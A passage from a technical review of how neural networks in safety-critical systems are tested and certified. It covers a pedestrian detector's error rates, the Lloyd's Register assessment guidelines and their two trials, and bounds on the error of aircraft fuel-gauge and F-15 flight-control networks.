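Here fᵢ is network i's estimate of the probability that the candidate is a pedestrian, and wᵢ is the probability, based on the candidate's outline, that it belongs to pose group i. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the networks return 0.9 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.78, which the program compares with a threshold.

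The whole system had 13 important settings, so the researchers chose them automatically. They added one stage at a time and kept only the combinations of settings for which no other gave both more detections and fewer false alarms. In a trial with two stages, this worked almost as well as testing every combination. A method that treated the two stages as independent did considerably worse, which suggests that the stages tended to make errors on the same candidates.

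The researchers tested the system by driving twice along the same route through the suburbs and centre of Aachen, Germany, at up to about 30 km/h. Ten actors stood by the road or crossed it according to a script, and ordinary pedestrians were also present. The researchers used the first drive (27 minutes) to choose the settings and the second (24 minutes) to measure performance. They used neither drive to train the networks. Because the route and script were the same both times, the results do not show how well the settings would work in another town.

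A person labelled the pedestrians in the recordings. The system had to detect those between 10 and 25 metres ahead and no more than 4 metres to either side. A detection counted as correct if its sideways error was at most 10% of the pedestrian's distance and its lengthways error at most 30%, which is 2 metres and 6 metres for a pedestrian 20 metres away. One detection could also count for several people walking close together.

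The researchers compared the full system with a version limited to about 100 milliseconds per frame and a version with only one camera. They also calculated separate results for pedestrians within 1.5 metres of the car's centre line, who were at particular risk. A trajectory is one pedestrian's path through the area, and a false track is a series of linked detections that never matched a real pedestrian:

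| | Two cameras | Two cameras, time limit | One camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All pedestrians (50 trajectories)** | | | |
| Detected, frame by frame (%) | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Trajectories detected at least once (%) | 78 | 78 | 82 |
| Trajectories detected at least half the time (%) | 62 | 64 | 68 |
| False detections per 1,000 frames | 23 | 27 | 110 |
| False tracks per minute | 3.5 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
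| **Directly ahead (10 trajectories)** | | | |
| Detected, frame by frame (%) | 80.9 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| Trajectories detected at least once (%) | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Trajectories detected at least half the time (%) | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| False detections per 1,000 frames | 0.69 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| False tracks per minute | 0.33 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| **Processing time per frame (ms)** | 162 | 101 | 638 |

The frame-by-frame detection rates for all pedestrians are similar because Gavrila and Munder set each version to detect about 60% on the first drive. This makes the false alarms easier to compare. The version with one camera had nearly five times as many false alarms per frame as the full system.

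The most encouraging figure is the 100% detection rate for pedestrians directly ahead, but it comes from only 10 trajectories. At best, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 26% of such pedestrians. A trajectory also counted as detected if the system recognised the pedestrian in a single frame, even if that was too late for the car to brake.

The second drive produced 17,390 frames in 24 minutes, or one every 83 milliseconds. Even the version with the time limit took longer than this on average to process a frame, so in live use it would have had to skip some frames, which could delay detection.

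### From errors per frame to errors per hour

A camera running at 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 frames (0.1%) results in 90 false alarms an hour.

A common remedy is to ignore a detection until it has appeared in several frames in a row. PROTECTOR's tracking program did this, with the number of frames as one of its 13 settings. If it required three frames, and errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three errors in a row would be one in a billion, and a false alarm would get through about once in 11,000 hours.

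But successive frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose each false detection has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The errors then come in runs averaging five frames, so 90 false detections an hour form 18 runs. Since 64% of the runs last at least three frames, requiring three detections in a row removes only about a third of them and leaves between 11 and 12 false alarms an hour.

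The Aachen results suggest that errors do persist like this. On the second drive, the full system made about 400 false detections, which formed about 84 false tracks, an average of nearly five per track. The tracking program had probably already removed the shortest runs, so the average would be lower without it. Gavrila and Munder gave a false detection on traffic infrastructure as a typical example. An object such as a signpost can look like a person in frame after frame as the car approaches.

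Missed detections also persisted across frames. The 50 trajectories averaged about 14 frames each, and the full system missed pedestrians in 39% of frames. If these misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in all 14 frames would be about two in a million, yet the system never detected 11 of the 50. Some trajectories were probably much shorter than average, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. More likely, some people were hard to detect throughout, perhaps because they contrasted poorly with the background. Gavrila had found in his earlier tests that contrast made a considerable difference.

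The full system's results correspond to about 210 false tracks per hour of driving in the whole area and 20 directly ahead. If the car braked for every track directly ahead, it would brake unnecessarily about once every three minutes.

### Measured performance and fitness for use

Gavrila and Munder warned against comparing such results across systems. Test sets were often small, many researchers did not specify what counted as a detection, and the number of false alarms could vary by orders of magnitude with the difficulty of the images. Images from a fixed surveillance camera pointing down at a road, for instance, have much simpler backgrounds than images from a camera in a moving car.

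They listed a competing system by Shashua and colleagues, which detected 96% of pedestrians moving into the car's path, with 5.6 false alarms per million frames. At the system's speed of 10 frames a second, this is one false alarm every five hours. The test drives lasted between one and five hours, so the rate is probably based on at most one false alarm. For stationary pedestrians outside the car's path, the same system detected 85%, with about 104 false alarms an hour.

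The Daimler researchers reported performance and did not claim that their systems were safe enough to certify. Gavrila wrote that work on his earlier prototype had only begun to move toward the reliability needed for deployment. Gavrila and Munder still thought that systems like PROTECTOR needed much more research before they performed well enough for real use, but they did not say what error rates would be good enough. Franke and colleagues had also listed legal liability among the questions to settle before customers could use their system in a city.

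Verifying any such target would have required far more driving than the second Aachen drive, which lasted 24 minutes. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes without cause less than once in 1,000 hours, a tester would need about 3,000 hours of representative driving without a false alarm.

In 2025 and 2026, the European consumer safety programme Euro NCAP tests pedestrian detection in production cars by its effect on a collision. Testers move an adult or child dummy into the car's path on a closed track and record whether the car stops in time or, if not, its speed at impact. A detection that comes too late to avoid the collision loses points, though it would have counted as a success in PROTECTOR's at-least-once figures. These staged tests provide little evidence of how often a car brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

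## The Lloyd's Register guidelines and their two trial assessments

Unlike DaimlerChrysler's researchers, who measured the errors of their own system, a certification body such as Lloyd's Register has to judge systems that other people have built. In the mid-1990s Lloyd's Register had no method for doing this with a neural network. Its software safety department, System Integrity and Risk Management, commissioned the Neural Computing Research Group at Aston University to develop one over three years.

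Lloyd's Register had commercial reasons too. It earned 57% of its income from ships in 1994, but it also worked for the chemical, oil and transport industries. Paven described safety-related networks as a potential new market in which the first company to offer assessments would have an advantage. The software assessors at Lloyd's Register were not specialists in neural networks, so they needed guidelines they could apply on a project of ordinary size.

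The Aston researchers limited the guidelines to multilayer perceptrons and radial basis function networks with fixed weights. They estimated that these made up 70% to 80% of applications in the modelling, monitoring and control of industrial processes. They left out networks that act directly as controllers or go on learning after installation, which raised problems they could not solve in the time available.

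### Treating data as part of the program

Nabney and colleagues extended their comparison of weights with machine code to the rest of the development process. The program that trains the network corresponds to a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, though the training program is smaller and simpler than most compilers.

The training data takes the place of the source code. Relabelling examples can change what the network does, just as editing lines of code changes a conventional program, so developers have to control the data as strictly as their other project documents. However, while an assessor can find a mistake in source code by reading it, Nabney and colleagues acknowledged that there were few objective tests of whether data was good enough or representative of the problem.

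Assessors were to judge both the process (whether the developers worked in a controlled and planned way) and the product (whether the network passed its tests and met its specification). Both are needed because a good test score means little if the developers used the test set to choose the network, and assessors can discover this only from the records of the process. A careful team can also produce a network that is not accurate enough.

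The guidelines did not generally require particular methods, because the field was changing quickly. This made them more widely applicable but left much to the assessor's judgement.

### What an assessor checks at each stage

Lloyd's Register kept the guidelines confidential, but Paven published the rules of good practice from which he had derived them, arranged by project stage.

In the first stage, problem definition, the developers can state limits on the network's errors, although they cannot write down the exact function it should compute. An assessor looks for the permitted range of each input, the largest acceptable error and failure rate, and any outputs that could make the equipment unsafe. The limits can vary with the danger. In one of Paven's examples, the error bars must stay within 1% of the predicted value when the temperature is above 100°C, and within 5% otherwise.

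He also gave "at most one major failure in 100 million hours of operation" as a suitable kind of requirement. This is clear, but demonstrating it would take about 34,000 years of running without failures, by the earlier calculation, so a specification can satisfy the guidelines without being testable.

The next stage is data collection. The assessor checks where the data came from, whether the developers changed their measuring methods partway through, and whether they collected it under the network's intended operating conditions. The data should include examples of every relevant kind of failure. Paven expected work on the data to take 30% to 40% of the development time.

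During data analysis, developers look for gaps, errors and unusual values. Deleting incomplete records can be dangerous. For example, if a sensor gives no reading above a certain temperature, deleting the incomplete records removes the hot conditions that the network most needs to learn. Deleting unusual values can similarly remove the only examples of a rare fault.

The assessor also checks whether one input can have several correct outputs. Suppose an engine produces the same torque with ignition settings of 10 and 30 degrees. A network trained in the usual way to predict the setting from the torque would return the average, 20 degrees, which may be wrong. Before training, Paven suggested comparing each example's output with that of the example whose input is most similar. Many large differences suggest more than one correct output, although noise or gaps in the data can also cause them.

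For classification, he recommended training on roughly equal numbers of examples from each class, so that the network does not neglect the rare ones. The developers then have to correct the network's probabilities for how often each class occurs in real use. Suppose faults make up half of the training examples but only 1% of real cases. If the network gives a case an 80% probability of being a fault, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying these by the real odds of 1 to 99 gives 4 to 99, or a probability of 3.9%. Without the correction, a system that raises an alarm at 9% would wrongly raise one for this case.

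The test data should also match real use. Suppose a network is wrong in 2% of cases at low engine speeds and 10% at high speeds. A test divided equally between the two gives an error rate of 6%, but in an engine that runs at low speeds 90% of the time, the network would be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. Paven proposed weighting the test examples to correct for such differences, which requires knowing how often each condition occurs.

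In model development, the assessor checks that the team tried simple models first and used the network only for the parts of the task that ordinary programming could not handle. Because training usually settles in a minimum near its starting point, the team should train each design several times from different random weights. It should record the random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the division of the data, so that an assessor can repeat the training and confirm that it produces the same network.

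Choosing between two designs requires a suitable test. Nicolas Fischer (1997), who continued the work in a second Aston thesis with the same title as Paven's, recommended McNemar's test when the developers can train each design only once. It uses only the test examples on which the two networks differ in whether they are right:

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of examples that only the first network gets right, and b is the number that only the second gets right. If the networks are equally accurate, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If a is 60 and b is 34 on 1,505 examples, the result is 6.6, so the difference is significant, although it is only 1.7 percentage points. Vivarelli and Williams found the same difference between their two Bayesian methods with 30 hidden units and one α for all features. It was smaller than the margin of error on either score, but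 it might have been significant on this test.

Paven also recommended combining different networks when a single one is not accurate enough. He cited an experiment in which Partridge and Yates trained 500 networks and took a majority vote among the best 15. Those 15 averaged 97.90% accuracy, and their vote was right 98.48% of the time. Replacing the best five with less accurate radial basis function networks raised the vote's accuracy to 98.51%. The best single network had scored 98.40%, so voting helped very little. If the networks had failed independently, a vote among three of average accuracy would have been right about 99.87% of the time. This supports the earlier doubt about voting among networks trained on the same data.

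Before accepting the results, the assessor checks the assumptions behind them, for instance that about 95% of the correct values should lie within two standard deviations of the predictions. Paven also cited a finding that the Gaussian approximation used in the evidence framework breaks down when there are fewer than three training examples per weight. The larger Aston network for road scenes had 4.1 examples per weight, so it would have passed this check, but it fell short of the five to ten that Penny and Roberts later proposed for choosing between networks.

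Assessing integration is closer to assessing ordinary software. The team tests the code that prepares the inputs and interprets the outputs, first separately and then together with the network. The documentation should explain how the rest of the system uses the outputs and what any human operator is expected to do.

Once the system is in use, it has to be monitored for novel inputs and growing errors. As an engine wears, for example, a network with fixed weights gradually becomes less accurate, and the developers may need to retrain it with newer data. Anyone installing a copy elsewhere must also check that conditions there are the same. Paven recommended retraining and retesting the network if there was any doubt.

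### Questar, a monitor of sleep

The Aston researchers and assessors from Lloyd's Register first tried the guidelines on Questar, a product that the University of Oxford had developed with the company Oxford Instruments. Questar used recordings of electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalograms, or EEGs) to help doctors diagnose sleep disorders.

Doctors traditionally divided a night's recording into 30-second periods and assigned each one to a stage of sleep. This took about an hour and could miss disturbances that lasted only a few seconds. Questar analysed the recording second by second and took 10 seconds to process the whole night. It calculated the probabilities of three states (wakefulness, dreaming sleep and deep sleep) and converted them into a score between −1 and 1.

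The two accounts differ on the type of network. Nabney and colleagues wrote that Questar used radial basis function networks, but Paven wrote that the developers had rejected these as too slow and used multilayer perceptrons. Paven described one network with 10 inputs and 6 hidden units for normal signals, a second for signals distorted by muscle activity, and a third for selecting between the first two.

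The assessors approved of much of the developers' work. The developers had compared several types of model and searched systematically for the best network size. They had also recorded the random starting weights and kept scripts of their experiments, so the results were repeatable. They had tested the product in clinical conditions and compared its results with manual analysis on 7,200 samples.

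The 7,200 samples are less impressive if each was one second long, because they would then cover only two hours of sleep, and neighbouring seconds are much alike. The correct labels were also uncertain. According to Paven, agreement between two doctors on 80% of the periods was very good, so even an excellent network would often disagree with the doctor who labelled the test data.

The developers wrote a functional specification early on, but the lead developer told the assessors that the team had not used it much. The developers did not set performance targets until the end of the project. A target set after the results are known is a weak test, because the team can choose a level the product has already reached. The developers agreed that earlier targets would have been useful.

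They had not asked doctors how harmful each kind of mistake would be, although the best decision depends on this. They had trained the network on equal numbers of examples from each class without correcting the probabilities afterwards. Paven accepted their explanation that this was a way of allowing for some mistakes being more harmful than others, but they had not documented it. He also thought they should have treated the product as safety-critical, since a patient with an undiagnosed sleep disorder might fall asleep while driving.

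The training data came only from healthy young women, because the developers believed that age, sex and health did not affect the relevant features of an EEG. Paven counted this as a good use of existing knowledge. But the product was intended for patients with sleep disorders, so the belief needed strong evidence. Nobody had tested how much the measurements varied between EEG recorders.

Two of the findings were more serious for safety. The developers had calculated confidence intervals, but these were unreliable on new data. The network also tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, and Questar had no monitor to detect such data. A signal from an unfamiliar recorder could therefore look like a brief awakening, one of the disturbances doctors wanted to find.

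### The engine-management network

The second trial concerned an engine-management project that Aston was running with the French company SAGEM. A car's engine computer uses measurements such as speed, load and temperature to look up the ignition timing and the amount of fuel in tables. Engineers fill in these tables by adjusting a real engine until it runs well in each condition.

The tables typically divided each measurement into 16 bands. Three measurements gave 4,096 combinations, and the engineers could test only some of them. The computer estimated the rest by drawing straight lines between the tested values, so the slope of its settings could change abruptly from one band to the next. The project aimed to replace this interpolation with a neural network, whose output would vary smoothly.

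At the time of the trial, the team had shown only that the idea worked on part of the problem. The assessors praised the technical standard, especially the work on error bars, and found three main weaknesses. The team had listed its objectives but had not ranked them, although the best settings involve trade-offs between performance, emissions, fuel economy and how the car feels to drive. Its data analysis was scattered across notebooks, and design features were hard to trace back to requirements. The team had also assumed, without testing it, that measurement errors followed a Gaussian distribution with the same spread everywhere.

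The last weakness can make error bars misleading. Suppose the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree in half of the conditions and 3 degrees in the other half. A model that assumes a constant spread would estimate a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees and give error bars of plus or minus 4.5 degrees. These would contain nearly all the correct values in the first half but only 86% in the second. Overall, they would contain 93%, close enough to the expected 95% that a small test might not reveal the problem.

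Nabney and colleagues concluded from the two trials that assessors could validate and verify a well-developed network about as effectively as conventional software. They blamed the shortcomings partly on the lack of standards and partly on the academic background of many developers, and expected both problems to be temporary.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Neither team was seeking a certificate, and one of the networks was unfinished. Aston had developed that network, and its own researchers helped to assess it. The lead engineers on both projects found the assessment useful and the procedure convincing, but this does not show whether it would have stopped an unsafe network from entering service. The trials do show that assessors using the guidelines could find real faults. Most were problems with the specification, the documentation or untested assumptions, and an experienced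 software assessor could recognise these without much knowledge of neural networks.

### From error bars to a failure rate

A safety case also needs a figure for how often the network will fail. Lloyd's Register's safety cases used safety integrity levels, each covering a range of failure probabilities. In Fischer's list, a level 1 system fails between once in 10 and once in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 system fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times.

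Paven found no method for calculating the failure rate of a network that predicts a number, so he proposed one, and Fischer made it the basis of a safety case. They started from a failure boundary, such as the highest speed an engine can withstand. If the error bars around a prediction reach the boundary, the system treats this as a warning. An undetected failure occurs when the error bars lie entirely on the safe side but the true value is beyond the boundary.

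Suppose the network predicts a value μ with a standard deviation σ, and the boundary is b. If the errors are Gaussian, the probability that the true value exceeds the boundary is

P = 1 − Φ((b − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The failure rate is the average of P over all the inputs the system will meet, with P set to zero wherever the error bars reach the boundary. As this average is usually too complicated to calculate exactly, Fischer proposed estimating it from a large random sample of inputs.

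In Paven's illustration, the boundary is 1.6. Suppose that σ is always 0.15 and that the error bars extend two standard deviations each way:

- In 90% of cases the network predicts 1.0. The error bars end at 1.3, and P is 0.00003.
- In 8% of cases it predicts 1.2. The error bars end at 1.5, and P is 0.0038.
- In 2% of cases it predicts 1.4. The error bars end at 1.7, so the system gives a warning.

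The undetected failure rate is 0.9 × 0.00003 + 0.08 × 0.0038, or about 0.00034 (one in 3,000 cases), which meets level 3. Nearly all the risk comes from the 8% of cases that are fairly close to the boundary but do not trigger a warning.

The method is attractive because it does not require the correct outputs. A tester would need almost 9,000 labelled examples without a failure to support the same claim directly, whereas this calculation can use as many unlabelled inputs as the developers like. But it depends on the error bars being right. If the network reports a standard deviation of 0.15 and the true one is larger, the warnings stay the same while the failure rate rises steeply:

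| True standard deviation | Undetected failures | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 in 3,000 | 3 |
| 0.225 | 1 in 155 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 36 | 1 |

An error of this size is fairly easy to detect, because with a true standard deviation of 0.225 only 82% of the correct values would lie within the error bars. A few very large errors are harder to detect. Suppose 99% of the errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, as reported, and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 0.60. The error bars would contain 94.9% of the correct values instead of 95.4%, and a tester would need about 10,000 independent labelled examples to see the difference reliably. But the failure rate would be about 1 in 500, six times the calculated rate.

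The calculation also requires a model of how often each input occurs in use. In the example, doubling the share of cases in which the network predicts 1.2 would roughly double the failure rate, whereas making the error bars too narrow by a third would raise it about nineteenfold.

Fischer recognised that the result depended on whether the error bars covered every source of uncertainty, and described several ways of producing them besides Bayesian training. One was to train a second network to predict the squared error of the first. If both networks learn from the same examples, the second may underestimate the errors, because a network usually fits its training examples better than new ones. Another was to leave out one training example at a time, retrain, and record the error on that example. This measures errors on unfamiliar examples, but in the Aston road-scene project it would have required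 5,832 extra training runs.

None of these methods can account for conditions missing from the data, as Paven pointed out about Questar's different recorders. Questar had shown that confidence intervals could fail on new data even when capable developers had produced them. A failure rate calculated from those intervals would have been wrong, and more unlabelled inputs would only have made the wrong figure more precise. To trust the calculation, an assessor would first have to test the intervals on labelled examples, particularly near the failure boundary, where examples are likely to be scarce. Most of the confidence in the final figure would come from a belief that itself needs evidence, as in Littlewood and Strigini's argument.

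The method does not apply directly to classifiers such as the one for road scenes. Paven had found no practical way to put error bars on class probabilities. He suggested sampling many sets of weights and seeing how much the probabilities varied. Bailey and colleagues later did something similar at Exeter.

He also considered a branch of learning theory that gives a guarantee for the whole range of inputs. For example, if a network misclassifies at most 5% of a sufficiently large random training set, it will very probably misclassify at most 10% of new examples from the same source. But the results covered only two-class problems, and the training set usually had to be extremely large because the theory allows for the worst case.

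## Aircraft networks outside vision: fuel measurement and flight control

A guarantee for every possible input is easier to obtain when a network has few input variables and a computer can calculate the correct outputs. Some aircraft tasks meet both conditions. Goodrich, an American aerospace supplier, worked out how to limit the error of networks that measure fuel. NASA flew networks that helped control an F-15 fighter.

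### Replacing a table with a network

The fuel in an aircraft's tank tilts and shifts as the aircraft pitches, rolls and accelerates, so the same sensor reading can correspond to different amounts of fuel. Engineers often handle this with a look-up table. They use a computer model of the tank to calculate the fuel quantity for many combinations of inputs, store the results, and have the gauge interpolate between them. The table grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with 21 values each require about 4 million entries, whereas a multilayer perceptron with 5 inputs and 20 hidden units has only 141 weights, including biases.

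Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at Goodrich, wanted to show that such a network could safely replace the table. In the US patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, Zakrzewski argued that networks seem unpredictable because people confuse training with operation. Training can give different results each time, but once the weights are fixed, the same inputs always produce the same output. An assessor could therefore ignore the training and compare the finished network with the table. If the table is acceptable and the network stays close enough to it everywhere, the network should be acceptable too.

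Lloyd's Register wanted records of the training process, partly because a test set is no longer an independent check once developers have used it to choose the network. A bound that holds for every input avoids this problem because it does not rely on a test set.

### From test points to every input

*Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) described a program that first measures the difference between the network and the table on a uniform grid of inputs. The program then uses the maximum rate at which the two functions can change to bound the error between grid points.

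With one input x, let e(x) be the network's output minus the table's. A Lipschitz constant K for the error is a number such that, for any two inputs x and y,

|e(x) − e(y)| ≤ K|x − y|

If the test points are a distance h apart, every input is within h/2 of one of them. The error there can differ from the error at that test point by at most Kh/2, so

|e(x)| ≤ max |e(xᵢ)| + Kh/2

Suppose the input is the aircraft's pitch angle, between −10° and 10°, and the program tests every half degree. The largest error at the 41 test points is 6 kg of fuel, and the error cannot change faster than 8 kg per degree. Every angle in the range is within 0.25° of a test point, so the error is at most 6 + 8 × 0.25 = 8 kg. If the error must not exceed 7 kg, halving the spacing is enough, provided no new test point has an error above 6 kg. No spacing can bring the bound below 6 kg, because an error of that size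 occurs at a test point.

The program can calculate K from the weights and the table. In a network with one input and tanh hidden units, unit j contributes at most |vⱼwⱼ| to the slope of the output, where wⱼ is its input weight and vⱼ its output weight, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. The sum of these products is an upper bound on the slope of the network. The steepest step between neighbouring table entries gives an upper bound on the slope of the table, and the sum of the two bounds is a safe value for K.

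This value is often much too high. If two hidden units have products of 3 and −2.9, the formula gives 5.9, but the network's slope never exceeds 3 in magnitude. Where both units respond most strongly, the slope is only 0.1 because their effects nearly cancel.

Zakrzewski therefore calculated separate constants for each cell of the grid, since few hidden units are at their steepest within any one small cell. He also used the slope of the error at the test points. If this slope changes by at most K′ per unit of x within a cell, the bound for one input becomes

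|e(x)| ≤ max |e(xᵢ)| + max |e′(xᵢ)| h/2 + K′h²/8

In the pitch example, if the slope at the test points is at most 1 kg per degree and K′ is 4, the same 41 tests give a bound of about 6.4 kg instead of 8 kg. Halving the spacing also reduces the last term to a quarter of its value.

Under the patent's criterion, the software is verified if the program can determine the bounds. This criterion is too weak, because finite bounds exist for any network of this type. An assessor has to compare the bounds with the largest error the aircraft can tolerate.

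### When the inputs are sensor readings

A fuel gauge may have to work from noisy and partly redundant readings, such as pressures, temperatures, accelerations and the travel times of ultrasonic pulses. For this case Zakrzewski placed the grid over the physical state of the tank instead of over the readings. The state might consist of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. For each state x, a simulation calculates the sensor readings ψ(x) and the true amount of fuel φ(x). If the noise is ζ and the network computes f, its error is

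f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x) = [f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)] + [f(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(ψ(x))]

The grid method bounds the first bracketed term. The second is at most the network's own Lipschitz constant multiplied by the largest possible noise. If the output changes by at most 2 kg per millibar of pressure, and the noise never exceeds half a millibar, the second term is at most 1 kg. Extra sensors do not enlarge the grid, because the number of tests depends only on how many variables describe the state.

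However, the bound depends on the accuracy of the simulation, because a network that agrees perfectly with a faulty model of the tank can still mismeasure the fuel in the real one. Zakrzewski suggested widening the noise limits to allow for differences between the model and the real tank, and accepted that certifying the network might mean certifying the simulation and the sensors as well. The method therefore shifts part of what must be proved from the network to the tank model. This is progress because engineers can check the model by putting measured amounts of fuel in a real tank.

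Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the bounds to networks whose units compute polynomials. They built the methods into a software tool and wrote that the FAA was in the process of qualifying it for use on flight-control networks. Qualifying a tool lets developers rely on its results without repeating the checks by hand, but does not certify any particular network. Because the qualification was still in progress, it shows only that the agency was examining the method.

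### The cost of a grid

With m points along each axis and n inputs, the program has to run mⁿ tests:

| Inputs | 21 points per axis | 100 points per axis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 441 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 million | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁰ |
| 35 | 1.9 × 10⁴⁶ | 10⁷⁰ |

Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, assumed a computer that could run 20 million tests a second. To test a grid with 21 points per axis, it would need just under 10 days for 10 inputs and more than 400 billion years for 20. Aston's road-scene classifier had 35 inputs. The bound also gets looser as inputs are added, because with n inputs the centre of a grid cell is √n times as far from the nearest test point as it is with one.

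In this patent application he proposed testing random inputs instead. The developers set a permitted error, draw inputs at random, and reject the network if its error exceeds the limit on any of them. The number of tests comes from the earlier calculation for testing without failures, but with much stricter figures. To show that the error exceeds the limit on fewer than one in a million inputs, with only a one-in-a-million chance of passing a worse network, the developers need 13.8 million tests, however many input variables the network has. For fewer than one in a billion, they need 13.8 billion, which would take the same computer less than 12 minutes. A more general formula, which also allows for some failures, would have required 6.9 × 10¹⁸ tests and about 11,000 years.

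Butler and Finelli's estimates of testing time were thousands of years because their tests had to run at the speed of real operation. A fuel network avoids this because a computer supplies both the test and the correct answer. But a network that runs 40 times a second produces 144,000 outputs an hour, so with one excessive error per billion inputs, it could still produce one about every 7,000 hours on average, rather than every billion hours.

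The random inputs must also have the same distribution as the inputs the aircraft will encounter. Zakrzewski regarded this as a possible weakness of the method, but pointed out that any statistical reliability calculation for aircraft certification needs a similar assumption.

### Formal verification of a fuel gauge

In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) objected that the safety claim no longer holds if the assumed distribution is even slightly wrong. They looked for a proof that covers the whole range of inputs. Their test case was a fuel gauge based on one of Zakrzewski's models.

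Their network estimated fuel mass from nine pressure readings and three acceleration readings. It had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 units, and about 3,300 weights. Each hidden unit was a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network consists of many linear pieces joined together, so an optimisation program can search for its largest error without relying on test points.

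The program needs a way to describe each ReLU using only linear conditions. Suppose the unit's input a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program introduces a variable z that can only be 0 or 1, and requires the output t to satisfy

t ≥ 0, t ≥ a, t ≤ uz, t ≤ a − l(1 − z)

These conditions force t to equal a when z is 1 and zero when z is 0. With 108 hidden units there are about 3 × 10³² combinations of zeros and ones, but the program can rule out large groups of them at once.

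The tank model contained curved functions such as sines and products. Sidrane and colleagues bounded each curve above and below with straight segments. The program therefore covers every possible combination of fuel and readings, and may include some impossible ones, so the largest error it finds is an upper limit on the true error.

The work still required a table, because the height of the fuel at each sensor depended on the shape of the tank, which was available only in that form. The table divided the problem into 7,488 cells. Computers with a total of 148 processor cores checked all the cells in 1.52 hours.

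The worst possible error was about 15%, and in most cells the limit was between 5% and 10%. A pilot could hardly rely on a gauge that might be 15% wrong, and the researchers suggested that the network might need retraining. Finding the worst possible error is more useful to an assessor than passing the network on its typical errors.

Random testing, with 63,000 samples for each band of fuel mass, found maximum errors clearly smaller than the proven limits. The researchers then ran the worst inputs that the optimisation program had found through the original tank model. The resulting errors were close to the limits, so most of the difference came from cases that the random samples had missed.

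The proof covers noise of up to three standard deviations on each of the 12 readings. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, all 12 stay within this range 96.81% of the time, so about one set of readings in 31 falls outside the guarantee. Wider limits would cover more sets but raise the worst-case error.

Unlike Goodrich's method, this one works on networks with several hidden layers and does not need a finer grid to tighten the bound. Sidrane and colleagues acknowledged that it could not handle networks with more than a million weights, and that more complicated tank models would slow it down.

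### The pre-trained network on NASA's F-15

NASA became interested in neural networks because of accidents in which at least 10 aircraft had major flight-control failures and more than 1,100 people died over about 30 years. NASA wanted a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flying by using its remaining control surfaces in unusual ways. The test aircraft was an F-15 with canards, which are small movable surfaces ahead of the wings.

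In 1999 NASA flew the aircraft with a pre-trained network that output stability and control derivatives. These numbers measure how strongly the forces and turning moments on the aircraft change with variables such as angle of attack or rudder position. The flight controller used them to determine how far to move each control surface.

Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, drew on this experience to set out a process for checking such networks. They included sample requirements for the F-15 network:

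| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Largest error | Below about 15% of the output's range |
| Root-mean-square error | Below about 5% of the output's range |
| Speed of operation | About 40 times a second |
| Program and data storage | Less than 512 KB |
| Working memory | 256 KB |
| Altitude | 5,000 to 50,000 feet |
| Airspeed | Mach 0.2 to 1.6 |

Paven had wanted developers to set limits like these before training. They exclude landing, and NASA classed the network as software for experimental vehicles, so the limits are not a standard for airliners.

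The designers divided the eight-input network into subnetworks with three to five inputs each, which made testing much easier. A grid with 21 points per axis has about 4 million points for five inputs and about 38 billion for eight.

NASA's process followed the normal stages of software development and added checks at each one. The requirements had to state the range of every input, the permitted errors and the contents of the training set. In the design stage, the team fixed the weights and tested the network on separate data, looking for sudden jumps in the output between training points. It could use conventional methods to check the code that evaluates the network. During integration, it had to confirm that the weights had not changed when loaded into the aircraft's computer and that other programs supplied data in the expected form. Testing then moved from a desktop simulation, through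 simulators with increasing amounts of real flight hardware, to the aircraft itself.

In the published data for Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4°, the training values of one derivative are 0.00093 at a sideslip angle of 5° and −0.001758 at 7.5°. The test value at 6.25° is −0.000415, which is almost exactly their average. The other test values at this angle of attack are also averages of their neighbours. Testing on the separate data could therefore reveal whether the network swung wildly between training points, a common result of overfitting, but not whether a straight line between those points described the real aircraft well.

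The sample requirements partly made up for this by calling for tests of how much error the aircraft could tolerate. Engineers had to show that the aircraft still handled acceptably when they doubled or halved three important derivatives. They also had to disturb each of the eight inputs, for example by up to 2° in angle of attack. If the aircraft flies well with a derivative wrong by a factor of two, an assessor can accept a less accurate network.

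### Limiting what the network can do

A limiter is a simple program that restricts the values entering or leaving a network. On the F-15, input limiters kept the network within the conditions for which NASA had trained it. At Mach 1.8, for instance, the network received a value of 1.6. This kept it from extrapolating, but its answer was correct for Mach 1.6 and not necessarily for the aircraft's actual speed. Zakrzewski's method needs a similar limiter because his bounds hold only inside the grid.

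Mackall and colleagues also described output limiters. Suppose a derivative should lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and the network returns 1.3. The limiter replaces this with 0.8. If the correct value is 0.3, the limiter reduces the error from 1.0 to 0.5, but it would leave an incorrect output of 0.7 unchanged.

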